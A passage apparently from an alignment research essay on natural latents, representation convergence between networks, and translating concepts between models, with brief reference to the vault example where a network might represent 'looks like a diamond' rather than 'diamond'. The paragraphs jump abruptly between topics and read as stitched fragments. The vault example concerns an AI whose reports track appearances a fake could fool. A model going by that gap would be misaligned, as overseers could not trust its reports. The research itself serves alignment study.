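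Most of this work compares how networks represent pictures and sentences. An agent also needs to predict what its actions will do, as de Blanc's models did. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the comparison to networks that make such predictions and describes the area as largely unexplored.

The surviving evidence that networks agree about neighbours is encouraging for ordinary cases. If two networks group the same photographs, a label that people attach to a group in one will probably fit the similar group in the other. But high agreement doesn't establish what the group represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this criticism in philosophical terms and connects it to the *disjunction problem*. In the vault example, the problem is whether a representation means "diamond" or "diamond or convincing fake". Two networks trained on the same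 footage could both represent "looks like a diamond" and match perfectly.

These scores don't measure mediation or redundancy either. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one of its writers warned that anyone trying to apply the work directly to language models was "probably very deeply confused". *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* might offer a better test. It predicts that as two observers' views overlap less, their shared concepts lose features one at a time rather than blur gradually, and it suggests looking for this in trained networks.

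### The five questions

In the coin example, Alice and Bob have different latents but make the same predictions from the start, and neither model has to change. The theorem therefore covers a change of concepts only when the predictions stay the same.

Alice can tell that a translation exists by inspecting only her own model. But to use it, she or somebody else has to find the right variables in Bob's model.

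Bob's latents contain all the information in Alice's natural latent and perhaps much more. For that one concept, a function maps his terms to hers, in the same direction as the maps of de Blanc and Armstrong.

If two latents are exactly natural over the same observations, they carry the same information, so there is a correct way to translate between them. Two latents that are only nearly natural can classify rare cases in opposite ways, as "red" and "smooth" do with the furred cube.

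Success here means proving a result for every model Bob might have, as long as he meets the conditions. ARC's demand for a method that works with any predictor is equally general, but the approximate guarantee is too weak for ARC because it limits only the average error.
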